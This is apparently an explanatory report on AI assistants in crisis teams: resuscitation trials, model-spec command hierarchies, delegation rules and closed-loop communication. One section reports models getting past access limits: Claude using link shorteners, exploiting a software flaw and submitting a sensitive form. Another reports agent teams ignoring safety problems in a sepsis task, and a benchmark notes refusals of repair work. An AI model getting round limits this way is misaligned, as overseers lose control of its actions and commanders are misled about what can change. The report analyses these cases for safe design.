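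The system's rules seem to have delayed shocks. InterFACE-AR did not allow a rhythm check before two full minutes of compressions, and it didn't prompt anyone to charge the defibrillator in advance, which experienced teams do, so shocks came at about 2 minutes and 15 or 20 seconds. Several teams with the card noticed a change of rhythm, stopped compressions early and gave the shock sooner. It isn't clear which group would have been better for a real child, since stopping early also interrupts compressions. Any system that relies on someone typing in events will lag behind them. Siebert and colleagues suspect this delayed shocks further, because the timer may have started when the nurse recorded that compressions had resumed, slightly after they actually had.

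The system also displayed calculated doses, but the proportion of doses off by more than 10% was similar in the two groups. With nine teams per group, the trial had little chance of detecting a rare tenfold error like the one in the girl's case.

The most encouraging result in the trial for designers of AI assistants is the 15-point drop in the leader's workload. Mental demand fell by 28 points and frustration by 38. Physical demand rose by 10, perhaps because leaders had to look around the room to see four separate displays. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower workload to the design, which gave the leader brief, relevant prompts and required no data entry from the leader. The documenting nurse did have to enter data, but still reported a workload about 14 points lower than that of nurses who kept the record on paper. The medication nurse's workload fell by 13 points, which was not statistically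 significant. That drop is nearly as large as the others, so it is weak evidence that the system failed to help with the drugs.

The teamwork result deserves less confidence. The people who scored the videos could see the headsets, and four of the nine leaders who used InterFACE-AR were resuscitation instructors, compared with one of the nine who used the card. Either could explain the 3.4-point gain. Teams whose leaders reported less mental effort also tended to score higher on teamwork, but this could be because better teams make the leader's job easier. Leadership scores were above 90% of the maximum in both groups, so they had little room to rise. Because the researchers tested the whole system at once, it is unclear whether the headsets added any benefit beyond that of the wall screen, which is much simpler to install.

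### A chatbot in a diabetic emergency

Monzani and colleagues asked twelve specialists to each lead a simulated emergency in which a child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a condition where a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The specialists had help from a GPT-4 chatbot that had the latest guidelines and could do calculations. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot on the User Experience Questionnaire, which runs from −3 to +3. They gave it +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency, −1.1 for dependability and −1.05 for clarity. Its recommendations were wordy, and the specialists had to filter and check them when they had the least attention to spare.

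The questionnaire measures how a product feels to use, so it can't show whether the child would have received better or worse treatment. Monzani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased the doctors' mental load, but they base this on observation and on what the doctors said afterwards. They report no workload scores and no comparison group without the chatbot. All 12 doctors had also served on the working group for Italy's guidelines on this emergency, so they had little use for a chatbot that repeated those guidelines. A junior doctor on a night shift might have rated it differently.

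GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, so newer models probably don't have some of its faults. Better instructions alone might have shortened its answers. Monzani and colleagues also complain that it could not flag that a surprising potassium result might have come from a damaged blood sample. A current model can readily do this once it has the result.

The chatbot needed a steady supply of precise, time-stamped data, and Monzani and colleagues argue that a team able to collect, check and enter all of it already knows how to treat the child. A stronger model wouldn't speed up data entry. Direct connections to the monitor, the laboratory system and the drug pumps would help much more, though they wouldn't capture a parent's remark that the child looks different from usual.

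Participants in the InterFACE-AR trial gave average ratings of 1.7 to 2.3 across the six scales of the same questionnaire. The two studies involved different emergencies and users, so the comparison is loose, but the gap on the practical scales is about three points out of a possible six. GPT-4 can do far more than a system that steps through a flow chart, but the simpler system gave each person only the information relevant to their job, and the nurse who supplied its data would have been keeping the record anyway.

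The AI assistants at the house fire and in the outage avoid most of this burden because they receive data without anyone typing it in, but at the girl's bedside, someone still has to tell the assistant what she was actually given intravenously.

### The synthetic pilot

Researchers funded by the US Office of Naval Research gave a machine a full place in a team before language models were good enough to try. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the task, in which a team of three flies a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. They communicate only by text message, and the work is time-sensitive, so a late message from one holds up the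 others.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the machine that took the pilot's place, using ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thought. The machine had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could handle misspelt messages and write its own. In test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889, while human pilots averaged 767. Cooke and colleagues still expected it to perform better independently than in a team. They predicted that it would offer and request information at the wrong times, interrupt at bad moments and give its teammates little backup.

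*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three groups of ten teams. The pilot was synthetic in the first group, an inexperienced human in the second, and an experimenter playing an experienced pilot in the third. Although the synthetic pilot had outscored the average human pilot in tests with software partners, teams that included it did only as well on the missions overall as teams with the human novice, and they processed targets less efficiently. Teams with the experienced pilot generally did best.

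Part of the reason may be how much the team members told each other. In 2017, Demir and colleagues reported that teams with a synthetic member both volunteered and requested information less often than all-human teams. The finding covers whole teams, so the two people may also have said less than they would have to a human pilot. When a team member doesn't volunteer needed information, the others have to notice that it's missing and spend time asking for it. At the house fire, the commander has no particular reason to ask about one firefighter's air, so an assistant that waited to be asked might never give the warning.

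Modern language models are unlikely to communicate so little, and the specialists who used the GPT-4 chatbot complained that it communicated too much. In both cases, the messages don't fit what a colleague needs at that moment. Fluency may not fix this, and an AI that performs very well alone may still be a mediocre team member.

### People and AI together

There is much more evidence on people who make decisions with help from an AI, mostly outside emergencies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. Combinations also tended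 to gain where people alone did better than the AI alone, and to lose where the AI did better.

No AI can run a whole resuscitation by itself, so the useful comparison for a hospital is between a team with an assistant and the same team without one, rather than between the doctor and the machine. The average effect of adding an assistant was positive. But the losses are relevant to the order for 2 mg. An AI is better than a stressed doctor at multiplying 0.01 by 20, and when the machine is better at a task, people tend to waste some of its advantage. They may overrule a correct warning or fail to take it in, as the dispatchers who received alerts about suspected cardiac arrests seem to have done.

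The experiments typically paired one person with one AI, without a crisis team's time pressure or division of labour, and all of them predate current models. They are a reason to measure what the whole team does with an assistant's advice, not just how often the advice is right.

### From manikins to patients

New members, human or machine, helped most with repeated tasks with a measurable target, such as the depth of compressions or the time between doses. They made less difference to the first few actions, which trained teams already perform quickly. Neither the coaches in Padua nor InterFACE-AR improved the leader's own performance. A new AI assistant should probably start with the repeated tasks, where its effect is also easiest to measure.

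Only one of the hospital and ambulance studies involved real patients. It is described in the review by Lauridsen and colleagues and covers 815 adults who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. After fire captains began to act as CPR coaches, the share of compressions with adequate depth rose from 69.8% to 80.4%, and the pause before shocks fell from about 13 seconds to 7. The improvement can't all be attributed to the coaches, because the crews also received training and moved the monitor to a better position at the same time, and the study reported no statistical tests. Compression depth also improved with a coach in the simulated arrests of Cheng, Duff and colleagues, where the gain was about three times as large. Perhaps manikin trials exaggerate the benefit by roughly that much, or perhaps the fire crews had less room to improve, since they started at 70% and the simulated teams without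 a coach managed only 38%.

Trials with manikins can't measure survival, the outcome that matters most. In the InterFACE-AR trial, the child's heart rhythm changed every four minutes according to a script, and in Padua it never changed. Nothing the teams did could save or kill the patient, so the trials could measure only how well people followed the recommended steps. Nobody has shown that lowering a leader's workload score by 15 points saves more children.

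Equipment also faces easier conditions in simulations than in hospitals. Researchers set up and calibrated the InterFACE-AR headsets before each session, whereas a hospital would have to keep them charged and ready at all hours. Real emergency departments have background noise, other patients and frightened relatives, which may interfere more with an assistant that depends on a microphone than with a nurse.

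None of these studies tested a new team member at a fire or in a computer outage, so the evidence for those settings is indirect at best. Software companies could collect better evidence than hospitals can. An online shop can rehearse an outage on a working copy of its systems, where reversing an update can actually restore payments or delete orders. The company could run the same failure with and without an AI assistant and measure the actual damage each time, which no hospital can do with a manikin.

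## Whose orders an AI follows and what it may do unasked

In the outage, the AI assistant can run the command that might restore service, but the commander has told everyone to change nothing. Suppose the operations lead now tells the assistant to reverse the update. Before connecting an assistant to the servers, the company has to decide who may give it orders, which order it should follow when two conflict, and what it may do without orders. Because there are several humans on the call, putting a human in charge doesn't answer these questions.

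### Who may give the assistant an order

The companies that make language models already rank the people who instruct the models. OpenAI (2025) does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A few root-level rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from the developer (the business that builds a product on the model) and then the user. Guidelines, such as a default writing style, rank last, and context is enough to override them. Web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

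In an emergency department, the hospital or its supplier would be the developer and everyone around the bed would be a user, so the ranking doesn't distinguish the team leader from the nurse who keeps the record. Speech from a microphone may not even count as a user's instruction, since OpenAI groups images and sound with quoted text. That default is sensible because the microphone also picks up the girl's father and doctors thinking aloud, but it means the hospital has to write its own rule about whose spoken orders the AI should follow, and on what subjects.

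Anthropic published a comparable document, called a constitution, for its Claude models in January 2026. It also ranks the company first, then the businesses that deploy the model, then users, though as degrees of trust rather than a strict order. A business may give different users authority over different matters, which is closer to what a crisis team needs. For example, the nurse drawing up drugs could ask for a new dose calculation, while only the leader could change the timing of rhythm checks. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. A hospital probably wants rules here, because staff need to know beforehand whose orders the assistant will take.

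Models don't always follow the ranking they were trained on. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover the whole Spec, including tone, and the models are no longer the newest, so a hospital can't use them to tell how often an assistant would obey the wrong person. It would have to test that with its own staff, at the noise levels they work in.

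### Two doctors, two doses

The team leader has ordered 2 mg of adrenaline for the girl, and the doctor managing her airway now says "0.2". Under OpenAI's Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so an assistant that treated both doctors as ordinary users would settle on 0.2 mg, the correct dose. If the doctors had spoken in the opposite order, it would have settled on 2 mg, a tenfold overdose.

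Unity of command suggests a better rule, that the leader's order stands until the leader changes it. Here, though, the leader is wrong, so the assistant should tell the leader about the conflict and give the fact that resolves it: "Two doses called, 2 and 0.2 milligrams. For 20 kilos it's 0.2." This takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with the leader. It also fits the Spec, which says a model should ask for confirmation before an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake. An assistant that thinks an order is harmful may have to refuse to help with it, but that is a separate problem from ranking orders.

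Many conflicts are too minor to raise with the leader. If the leader wants the next dose after three minutes, a colleague says five, and the guideline allows both, the assistant should set its timer for three minutes and say nothing.

### When the hospital or the maker has set a limit

Suppose another hospital connects its assistant to the drug pumps but forbids it to change their rate. During a cardiac arrest, the leader tells it to change the rate. The hospital's limit applies because developers outrank users. The assistant should immediately say that it can't change the rate and that a nurse has to, since the team could easily assume from its silence that it has complied. The limit restricts only the assistant, so the leader can still have a nurse make the change.

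A hospital's limit on what the assistant may do should hold even when the doctor in command disagrees with it. The doctor knows more about the patient, but the people who wrote the rule had time to think about what happens when the assistant mishears, and a commander in a hurry can't easily redo that work. If the hospital expects exceptions, it can decide in advance who may lift the limit and how.

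Limits set by the model's maker are more awkward because nobody on site can lift them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on repairing online services, flags "cyber refusals" in the results for leading models. Presumably the models declined work that looked too much like hacking. OpenAI also wants a model to default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. This is reasonable for most office work, but in an emergency doing nothing can also kill someone. Teams should try to find these refusals in rehearsals and have a person ready to take over the job.

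### When command changes hands

Ten minutes into a resuscitation, a senior paediatrician walks in and starts giving orders. The paediatrician may be taking over, advising or thinking aloud. An assistant that follows whoever is most senior or sounds most confident will sometimes switch to a new commander while the team is still following the old one.

Under Google's guide to managing incidents, the outgoing commander explicitly tells the successor that they are now in command, and stays on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges it. An assistant can listen for this exchange and then show the new commander's name on a screen, where anyone can correct it. If a newcomer's orders conflict with the leader's before any handover, the assistant can ask who is leading. The question might also help the team, since many French hospitals don't designate a leader.

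The new commander also inherits whatever the old one allowed the assistant to do, perhaps without knowing it. Under the 2025 Spec, only the original user or the developer can change the agreed limits on what a model does by itself. Read literally, this rule would leave a doctor who has gone home in control of the assistant's permissions. The hospital can avoid this problem by attaching permissions to the post of commander. Timekeeping and monitoring should continue through a handover, but it seems safer if any permission to change something lapses until the new commander renews it.

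### When the commander doesn't answer

At the house fire, the assistant has about two minutes to give a useful warning about the firefighter's air. It tells the commander and gets no reply. The commander may be busy, may not have heard, or may have a broken radio, and the assistant can't tell which.

The assistant shouldn't start redirecting crews when the commander doesn't answer, because it doesn't gain the commander's authority. But the fire service can approve a narrower step in advance. If the commander doesn't answer within, say, 20 seconds, the assistant gives the reading to the firefighter, who decides whether to leave, and to the safety officer, who already has the authority to stop unsafe acts. This is a delegated action, one the assistant may take without a fresh order because the commander approved it beforehand, in this case through the service's standing rules.

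OpenAI's 2025 Spec requires a time limit on every such approval, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new one. That makes sense for an assistant that changes server settings, but for one that monitors the air supply, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing. The limit should therefore apply to the changes an assistant makes and not to its warnings.

### Levels of automation

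In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that later researchers use, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the human. At level 8 it reports only if asked, at level 9 it reports only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

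A single level of automation is too crude a description for an assistant with several jobs. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. During an outage, an assistant might collect and analyse logs unsupervised, suggest one repair, and run it only after the commander agrees.

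For a crisis team, the important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, where the assistant stops needing the commander's consent and instead goes ahead unless the commander vetoes the action. A commander who is talking to someone else may not take in "I'll reverse the update in 30 seconds unless you say stop" before the time is up. A veto therefore suits actions that would do little harm if the commander missed the warning. Requiring consent takes the commander's attention each time, and OpenAI warns that asking about trivial steps can train people to approve everything automatically.

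### What intensive-care experts would hand over

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked which parts of intensive-care work an AI should do. They observed 30 morning shifts to identify six core tasks. Data scientists then chose the best division of labour for each task over three anonymous rounds, and after each round they saw the group's answers and reasons. The researchers also interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses.

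| Task | Data scientists' choice | Agreement in the last round | Said AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | AI works alone, and people step in when it fails | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting | AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing | AI helps, but people are always needed | 90.1% | 92% |
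| Diagnosing | AI helps, but people are always needed | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | No useful role for AI | 90.1% | 0% |

The clinicians broadly agreed with these choices. In the girl's case, they would let the assistant watch the monitor on its own but not decide on adrenaline. However, the panel was small. The study recruited 19 data scientists, but one expert makes up 9.1% of the panel in its results, which implies 11 answers. If so, the consensus on monitoring came from eight people.

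The experts were also considering ordinary intensive care and what AI could eventually do. One defended fully automatic monitoring by saying that if it sometimes failed, "it's not that patients will die from this". But somebody might die if monitoring failed during a cardiac arrest or a search of a burning house. A task's name is too broad a basis for deciding what to delegate, because "monitoring" includes both taking a routine blood pressure reading and tracking someone's last minutes of air.

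### A test for delegated action

A better approach is to judge each action by whether anyone can reverse it, how much harm a delay would do and whether the team will see it happen. The harm from delay is the reason to let the AI act unasked at all. A mistake does less harm if someone can reverse it, but people can only reverse a mistake they have noticed.

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Cost of waiting for an answer | Will the team see it? | Sensible rule |
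|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce that a rhythm check is due | Yes, the leader can overrule it at once | A late check | Yes | Act unasked |
| Warn a firefighter directly about low air | Partly, since the crew may already have turned back | Possibly a life | Only if the assistant also tells the commander | Act unasked if the commander doesn't answer |
| Restart one of several identical web servers | Yes | More failed payments | Only if the assistant announces it | Act unless the commander vetoes it |
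| Reverse the software update | No, if it deletes orders | Lost sales | Missing orders may go unnoticed for days | Act only with consent |

An assistant may sometimes act unasked even when the action doesn't meet every criterion, as the air warning shows. The firefighter might respond to the warning by leaving early and abandoning someone trapped upstairs, which may be irreversible. But the assistant is only supplying a fact, and the firefighter could die if it waits.

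### AI agents in a computer outage

Outages test these rules most, because the assistant can carry out a repair as well as suggest one. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on large online services, describes four such agent systems that their operators report using on live services. The review finds large cuts in the time needed to diagnose and respond to faults, but cautions that every report comes from the company that built the agent and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

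In experiments covered by the review, de Castro and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair faults in a test version of a 5G phone network's central system. Giving the agents access to tools raised their average success rate from 10.9% to 61.1% across 900 experiments, while using a larger model did not by itself guarantee success. This is a strong argument for connecting an assistant to the systems it helps repair. But nearly four in ten repair attempts with tools still failed, and an agent with tools can leave a service in a worse state than before.

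STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues built in 2025, requires that the system it is repairing can return to a safe state if a repair fails. On two sets of benchmark problems, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, so the safeguard doesn't seem to have made it less effective. But the safeguard works only for changes that a computer can undo, and software can't unsend an email telling customers that their orders have failed.

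An AI's permission to look at a system should also be separate from its permission to change it. *AOI* (2026), which describes another operations agent, criticises existing systems for mixing the two. It divides the work among several agents instead of relying on written instructions to a single model. If the order is to change nothing, the company can switch off the part that makes changes while the part that reads the logs keeps running, so obedience no longer depends on how the model interprets the order.

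Tests of these agents need to check how an agent made a repair as well as whether it worked. Fu and colleagues built 20 tasks by introducing faults into real open-source applications under steady traffic. Their tests check whether the system still works properly and whether the agent repaired it safely. A test that checked only whether payments had resumed would pass an agent that had deleted every order since the update.

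In the shop's outage, the assistant can keep reading while the commander's order stands, but it should keep its searches small because a heavy one can slow down a struggling database. It can find out what the update changed and whether reversing it would affect customer orders, then bring the commander one proposal with the time it would take and the number of customer orders at risk. If the operations lead says "just roll it back", the assistant should still follow the commander's order and tell them both that their instructions conflict. Google's guide allows only the operations team to change the system during an incident and warns against well-meaning engineers who make changes without telling anyone. An assistant with its own access to the servers could easily make the same mistake.

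Afterwards, the company might consider delegating the reversal for next time. Suppose an outage costs $2,000 a minute, the commander takes three minutes to answer, and the reversal has a 60% chance of working. Acting without asking then saves, on average:

0.6 × 3 × $2,000 = $3,600

If there is also a 30% chance that the reversal deletes $20,000 worth of orders, the expected loss is larger:

0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000

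On these figures, the assistant should ask. But suppose it first spends a minute copying the orders, which cuts the cost of restoring them to $1,000. The saving falls to $2,400 because two minutes remain, but the expected loss falls to $300, so delegation now looks sensible. OpenAI's 2025 Spec likewise recommends backing up before any step that can't be undone.

The company should make this calculation before an outage. If the assistant could override an order to "change nothing" during an outage based on its own calculation, the commander could not rely on any order. The company should also write the requirement to protect orders into its own instructions because, according to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision moved OpenAI's rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so an impatient user can now explicitly override it.

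### Why a blocked assistant should stop and report

If the commander approves the reversal but the servers reject the command because the assistant's account lacks permission, the assistant may be able to find another way in, such as a password that someone left in a log. Capable models sometimes take such routes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

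Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These examples can't show how often this happens, and none was an emergency. Still, a model that works around a limit to finish a routine task may well do the same in an emergency, such as when a shop is losing thousands of dollars a minute.

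The assistant usually can't tell whether a block is an oversight or a precaution. The operations lead may have locked the servers because a database repair is half finished and a reversal would corrupt the database. Getting around the lock would also mislead the commander, who would still believe that nothing could change. The assistant should stop and immediately report what blocked it and which options someone could authorise. If it stops silently, the commander will be waiting for a repair that isn't coming.

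A person on the call can often lift a mistaken block in seconds, and if that is likely to take longer, the company can approve a second route in advance. Stopping will still occasionally take longer than a workaround, and skilled people do get around obstacles in emergencies, sometimes to good effect. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's revised Spec also rules out getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Another of its rules requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the situation looks like a test. Teams that rehearse with an assistant need that rule because the assistant might otherwise treat a real outage as another drill.

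### When the assistant is several agents

An assistant that sounds like one AI may be several agents, with one transcribing speech, another calculating doses and a third keeping the record. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team behaves as safely as a single agent. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

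The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Nobody could have met both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated only the 27 patients it had to catch would cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending, and teams missed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two Opus models and only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so a hospital can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's strength or from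 tests of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

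These agents were writing software and all ran on Anthropic's models, so the size of the effect may differ in a live emergency. But the same failure could happen at the girl's bedside. The transcribing agent correctly hears "two milligrams", the recording agent writes it down and the timing agent starts the clock for the next dose. Each does its own job without comparing the order with her weight. One agent should have the explicit task of checking orders against the information the other agents have, and the authority to raise concerns. The commander also needs to be able to stop all the agents with one order, and OpenAI's 2025 Spec requires a model that delegates work to make sure its sub-agents obey such a request.

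## Closed-loop communication with an AI in the loop

If a team leader says "two milligrams" without naming the drug or the person who should draw it up, the nurse preparing drugs may hear the order correctly, mishear it or assume it was for someone else, and the leader can't tell which. The standard remedy is closed-loop communication, in which a named receiver repeats the order back and the sender confirms it.

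### What each step proves

Aldridge, Purdell-Lewis and Finucane, in *Catch the Ball and Close the Loop*, call the three steps the call-out, the check-back and the closed loop. A report that the job is done makes a useful fourth step, since a nurse can repeat an order perfectly and then get called away. Suppose the drug nurse's name is Maria and everyone follows the procedure:

| Step | What people say | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
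|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a named receiver | "Maria, adrenaline, two milligrams" | The leader has picked someone for the job | Maria may not have heard |
| Check-back | "Adrenaline, two milligrams" | Maria heard the words | She may not understand them, or the order may be wrong |
| Confirmation | "Correct" | The leader accepts what Maria repeated | The leader may have answered from habit |
| Report of completion | "Adrenaline in, two milligrams" | Maria believes she has given it | The drug may have leaked from a displaced line |

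Everyone in this case communicates properly, but the girl still gets ten times the right dose. Closed-loop communication catches differences between what the sender said and what the receiver heard. It catches the sender's mistake only if someone notices it when the message is repeated back.

A check-back that adds information is more likely to make that happen. If Maria answers "two milligrams, so 20 millilitres", she shows that she knows what the order means in practice, and 20 mL is a startling amount to push into a small child. *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, a study of nursing and medical students, describes a similar exchange in which a student leader asked how often the team could give adrenaline. One nursing student answered every 3 to 5 minutes, and another pointed out that it was still too soon for the next dose.

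Many people who use the term "closed-loop communication" can't say what it means. Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, surveyed staff at a British veterinary hospital before a training trial. Of the 33 who replied, 30 said they understood the term, but only four could describe its three steps. Published definitions also differ. Some have only two steps, and some accept any audible acknowledgement, such as "okay", as the second. A hospital should choose a definition before it configures an assistant, because software that counts "okay" as a check-back will treat many orders as safe when nobody has repeated the dose.

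Fire crews have a stronger reason to repeat orders, because a commander on the radio can't see anyone nod. The commander usually calls a crew by name, waits for an answer, gives the order and listens for the crew to repeat it. If the commander tells the two firefighters upstairs to leave the building, the reply "leaving by the front stairs" shows that they understood, while "copy" shows only that somebody heard something. The commander still needs to hear from them once they are outside.

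### Evidence from human teams

The best-known study of whether closed loops help is *Closed-loop communication improves task completion in pediatric trauma resuscitation* (2018). El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues reviewed videos of 89 trauma cases at an American children's trauma centre and identified 387 verbal orders from team leaders. Of these orders, 96% were audible, but leaders directed only 33% at a particular person, and only 26% ended in a closed loop. Teams completed the closed-loop orders sooner, with a hazard ratio of 3.6, meaning that at any given moment they were completing outstanding closed-loop orders at 3.6 times the rate of open ones.

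That is a large difference, but the study was observational. Someone who repeats an order back is probably free to carry it out, and leaders may take more care over urgent jobs. Either would make closed-loop orders get done faster even if the repetition itself did nothing. The study also measured speed, which doesn't show whether the team carried out the order correctly, for example by giving the right dose.

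Closed loops seem to be rare in ordinary practice. Calder, Mastoras and colleagues (2017), in *Team communication patterns in emergency resuscitation*, observed 12 live resuscitations of adults in Ottawa and recorded 2,128 exchanges of information. Requests made up 18.3% of these and read-backs 2.9%, or about one read-back for every six requests. A single observer took notes by hand, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. In 30 simulated resuscitations they analysed from video, acknowledgements made up 13.8% of exchanges, compared with 5.2% in the live cases. People may communicate more carefully when they know it is an exercise, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on simulations here.

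Most unclear communication does little damage. *Assessment of Non-Routine Events and Significant Physiological Disturbances during Emergency Department Evaluation* (Alberto, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) reviewed videos of 26 children with head injuries and counted 104 occasions, an average of four per child, when someone had to ask for clarification. This was the most common cause of delays shorter than a minute, but the rate of such delays had no detectable link with how long the children had low oxygen or low blood pressure. A team can usually stop to ask "what was that?" without harming the patient, and the danger lies mainly in the few cases where nobody asks.

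*Unravelling technical domain barriers and non-technical skill barriers among interprofessional teams* (Prakash, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 hospital staff in India about what had gone wrong in the cardiac arrests they had been involved in treating over the past year. A quarter said closed-loop communication was lacking often or very often, and another 22% said it was sometimes lacking.

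The survey's statistical results are less useful. A lack of closed-loop communication strongly predicted a poor score for teamwork and leadership, but that score is the sum of nine answers, including the one about closed loops. Respondents who said their teams followed CPR standards were less likely to have a poor score (10% against 31%), but they supplied both answers from memory. There also seems to be a labelling error. According to the text, 68 people reported that standards were followed, but in the results table, 68 is the number who encountered failures to follow them "very often".

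### When the assistant receives an order

An assistant that receives an order should repeat its content. Suppose the leader of a team treating a 20-kilo child asks the assistant to put the adrenaline dose on Maria's screen and says "two milligrams". If the assistant answers "okay" and displays the number, it has passed on a tenfold error and made it look official. If it answers "adrenaline, two milligrams", the leader has a chance to catch the slip. "Adrenaline, two milligrams, for a 20-kilo child" is better, because it puts the two conflicting numbers side by side. But this assistant can work out that the dose is ten times too high, so it should say so outright rather than just repeat the order.

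The leader may never confirm the check-back. In the final exercise of the trial by Walesby and colleagues, someone answered an order in 157 exchanges, and in 73 of them the sender said nothing further. An assistant that always waited for "correct" would therefore get no confirmation nearly half the time.

The need for confirmation should probably depend on the order. When the leader asks for a three-minute timer, the assistant can say "three minutes, started" and carry on, since anyone can correct the timer later. If the commander in the outage says "roll it back", the assistant should name the update it is about to reverse and wait for a clear yes.

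### When the assistant sends a message

Suppose the leader gives the order to Maria and the assistant has to step in. It should address the leader by name: "Dr Okafor, adrenaline for 20 kilos is 0.2 milligrams. I heard two." Without the name, each of five busy people has to work out whether the message is for them and may leave it to someone else.

If the leader replies "0.2, thank you" to the assistant's correction, the dose is settled. If the leader says only "okay", the assistant should ask which dose they want, because they could be agreeing to the correction or just acknowledging that the assistant spoke.

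A clear answer from the leader isn't enough, because Maria has the syringe. She may have missed the correction while looking for a needle and still be drawing up 20 mL. The new dose is a new order and needs its own loop, ending with Maria repeating "0.2 milligrams". If she says nothing, the assistant should tell the leader that she hasn't confirmed the change. Designers can easily overlook this step, because a system that tracks only its own conversation will record a success as soon as the leader agrees.

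A language model typically produces output only in response to input, so the software around it has to detect when a question goes unanswered. The software has to start a timer whenever the assistant asks something and prompt the model again if no reply arrives. It also has to distinguish an unanswered question from an answer the microphone missed, so the assistant should follow up with a question ("Did you get the dose, Dr Okafor?") rather than complain that nobody replied. How long it should wait depends on what the leader is doing and how soon the drug will be given.

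### When the assistant listens for open loops

In the third position, the assistant isn't part of the exchange at all. It listens to the humans and keeps track of which orders nobody has answered. In the original case, it would go through the order like this:

1. The leader says "two milligrams". The assistant recognises an order with no drug and no receiver. It can infer adrenaline from the heart rhythm and the time, but it can't infer who is supposed to act.
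2. Nobody repeats the order. Maria may be drawing it up silently, or she may not have heard.
3. The assistant asks: "Two milligrams of which drug, and who has it?"
4. The leader says "Adrenaline, Maria", and Maria says "adrenaline, two milligrams".

The loop is now closed, but the dose is still wrong. An assistant that checks only whether someone answered would miss the error, so it needs to check separately whether the order makes sense. It should do this at the first step, as soon as it has identified a plausible drug, and wait until the dose is right before asking who is responsible.

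Comparing an order with its check-back also takes more than matching numbers. Suppose Maria answers "two mils". She probably means millilitres, in which case she is about to give the correct dose of 0.2 mg and has either misheard the leader or corrected the order without saying so. But some people say "mils" for milligrams. Software that checks only the number would accept the reply in either case. Because the unit is unclear, the assistant should ask for the dose in milligrams.

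To do any of this, the assistant has to separate the voices, recognise which remarks are orders, link each reply to the right order and decide when a reply is overdue. Sound alone will sometimes mislead it. After giving an order, the leader may look at Maria and see her nod and hold up the syringe, so both of them know that she heard it, but the assistant has heard no reply.

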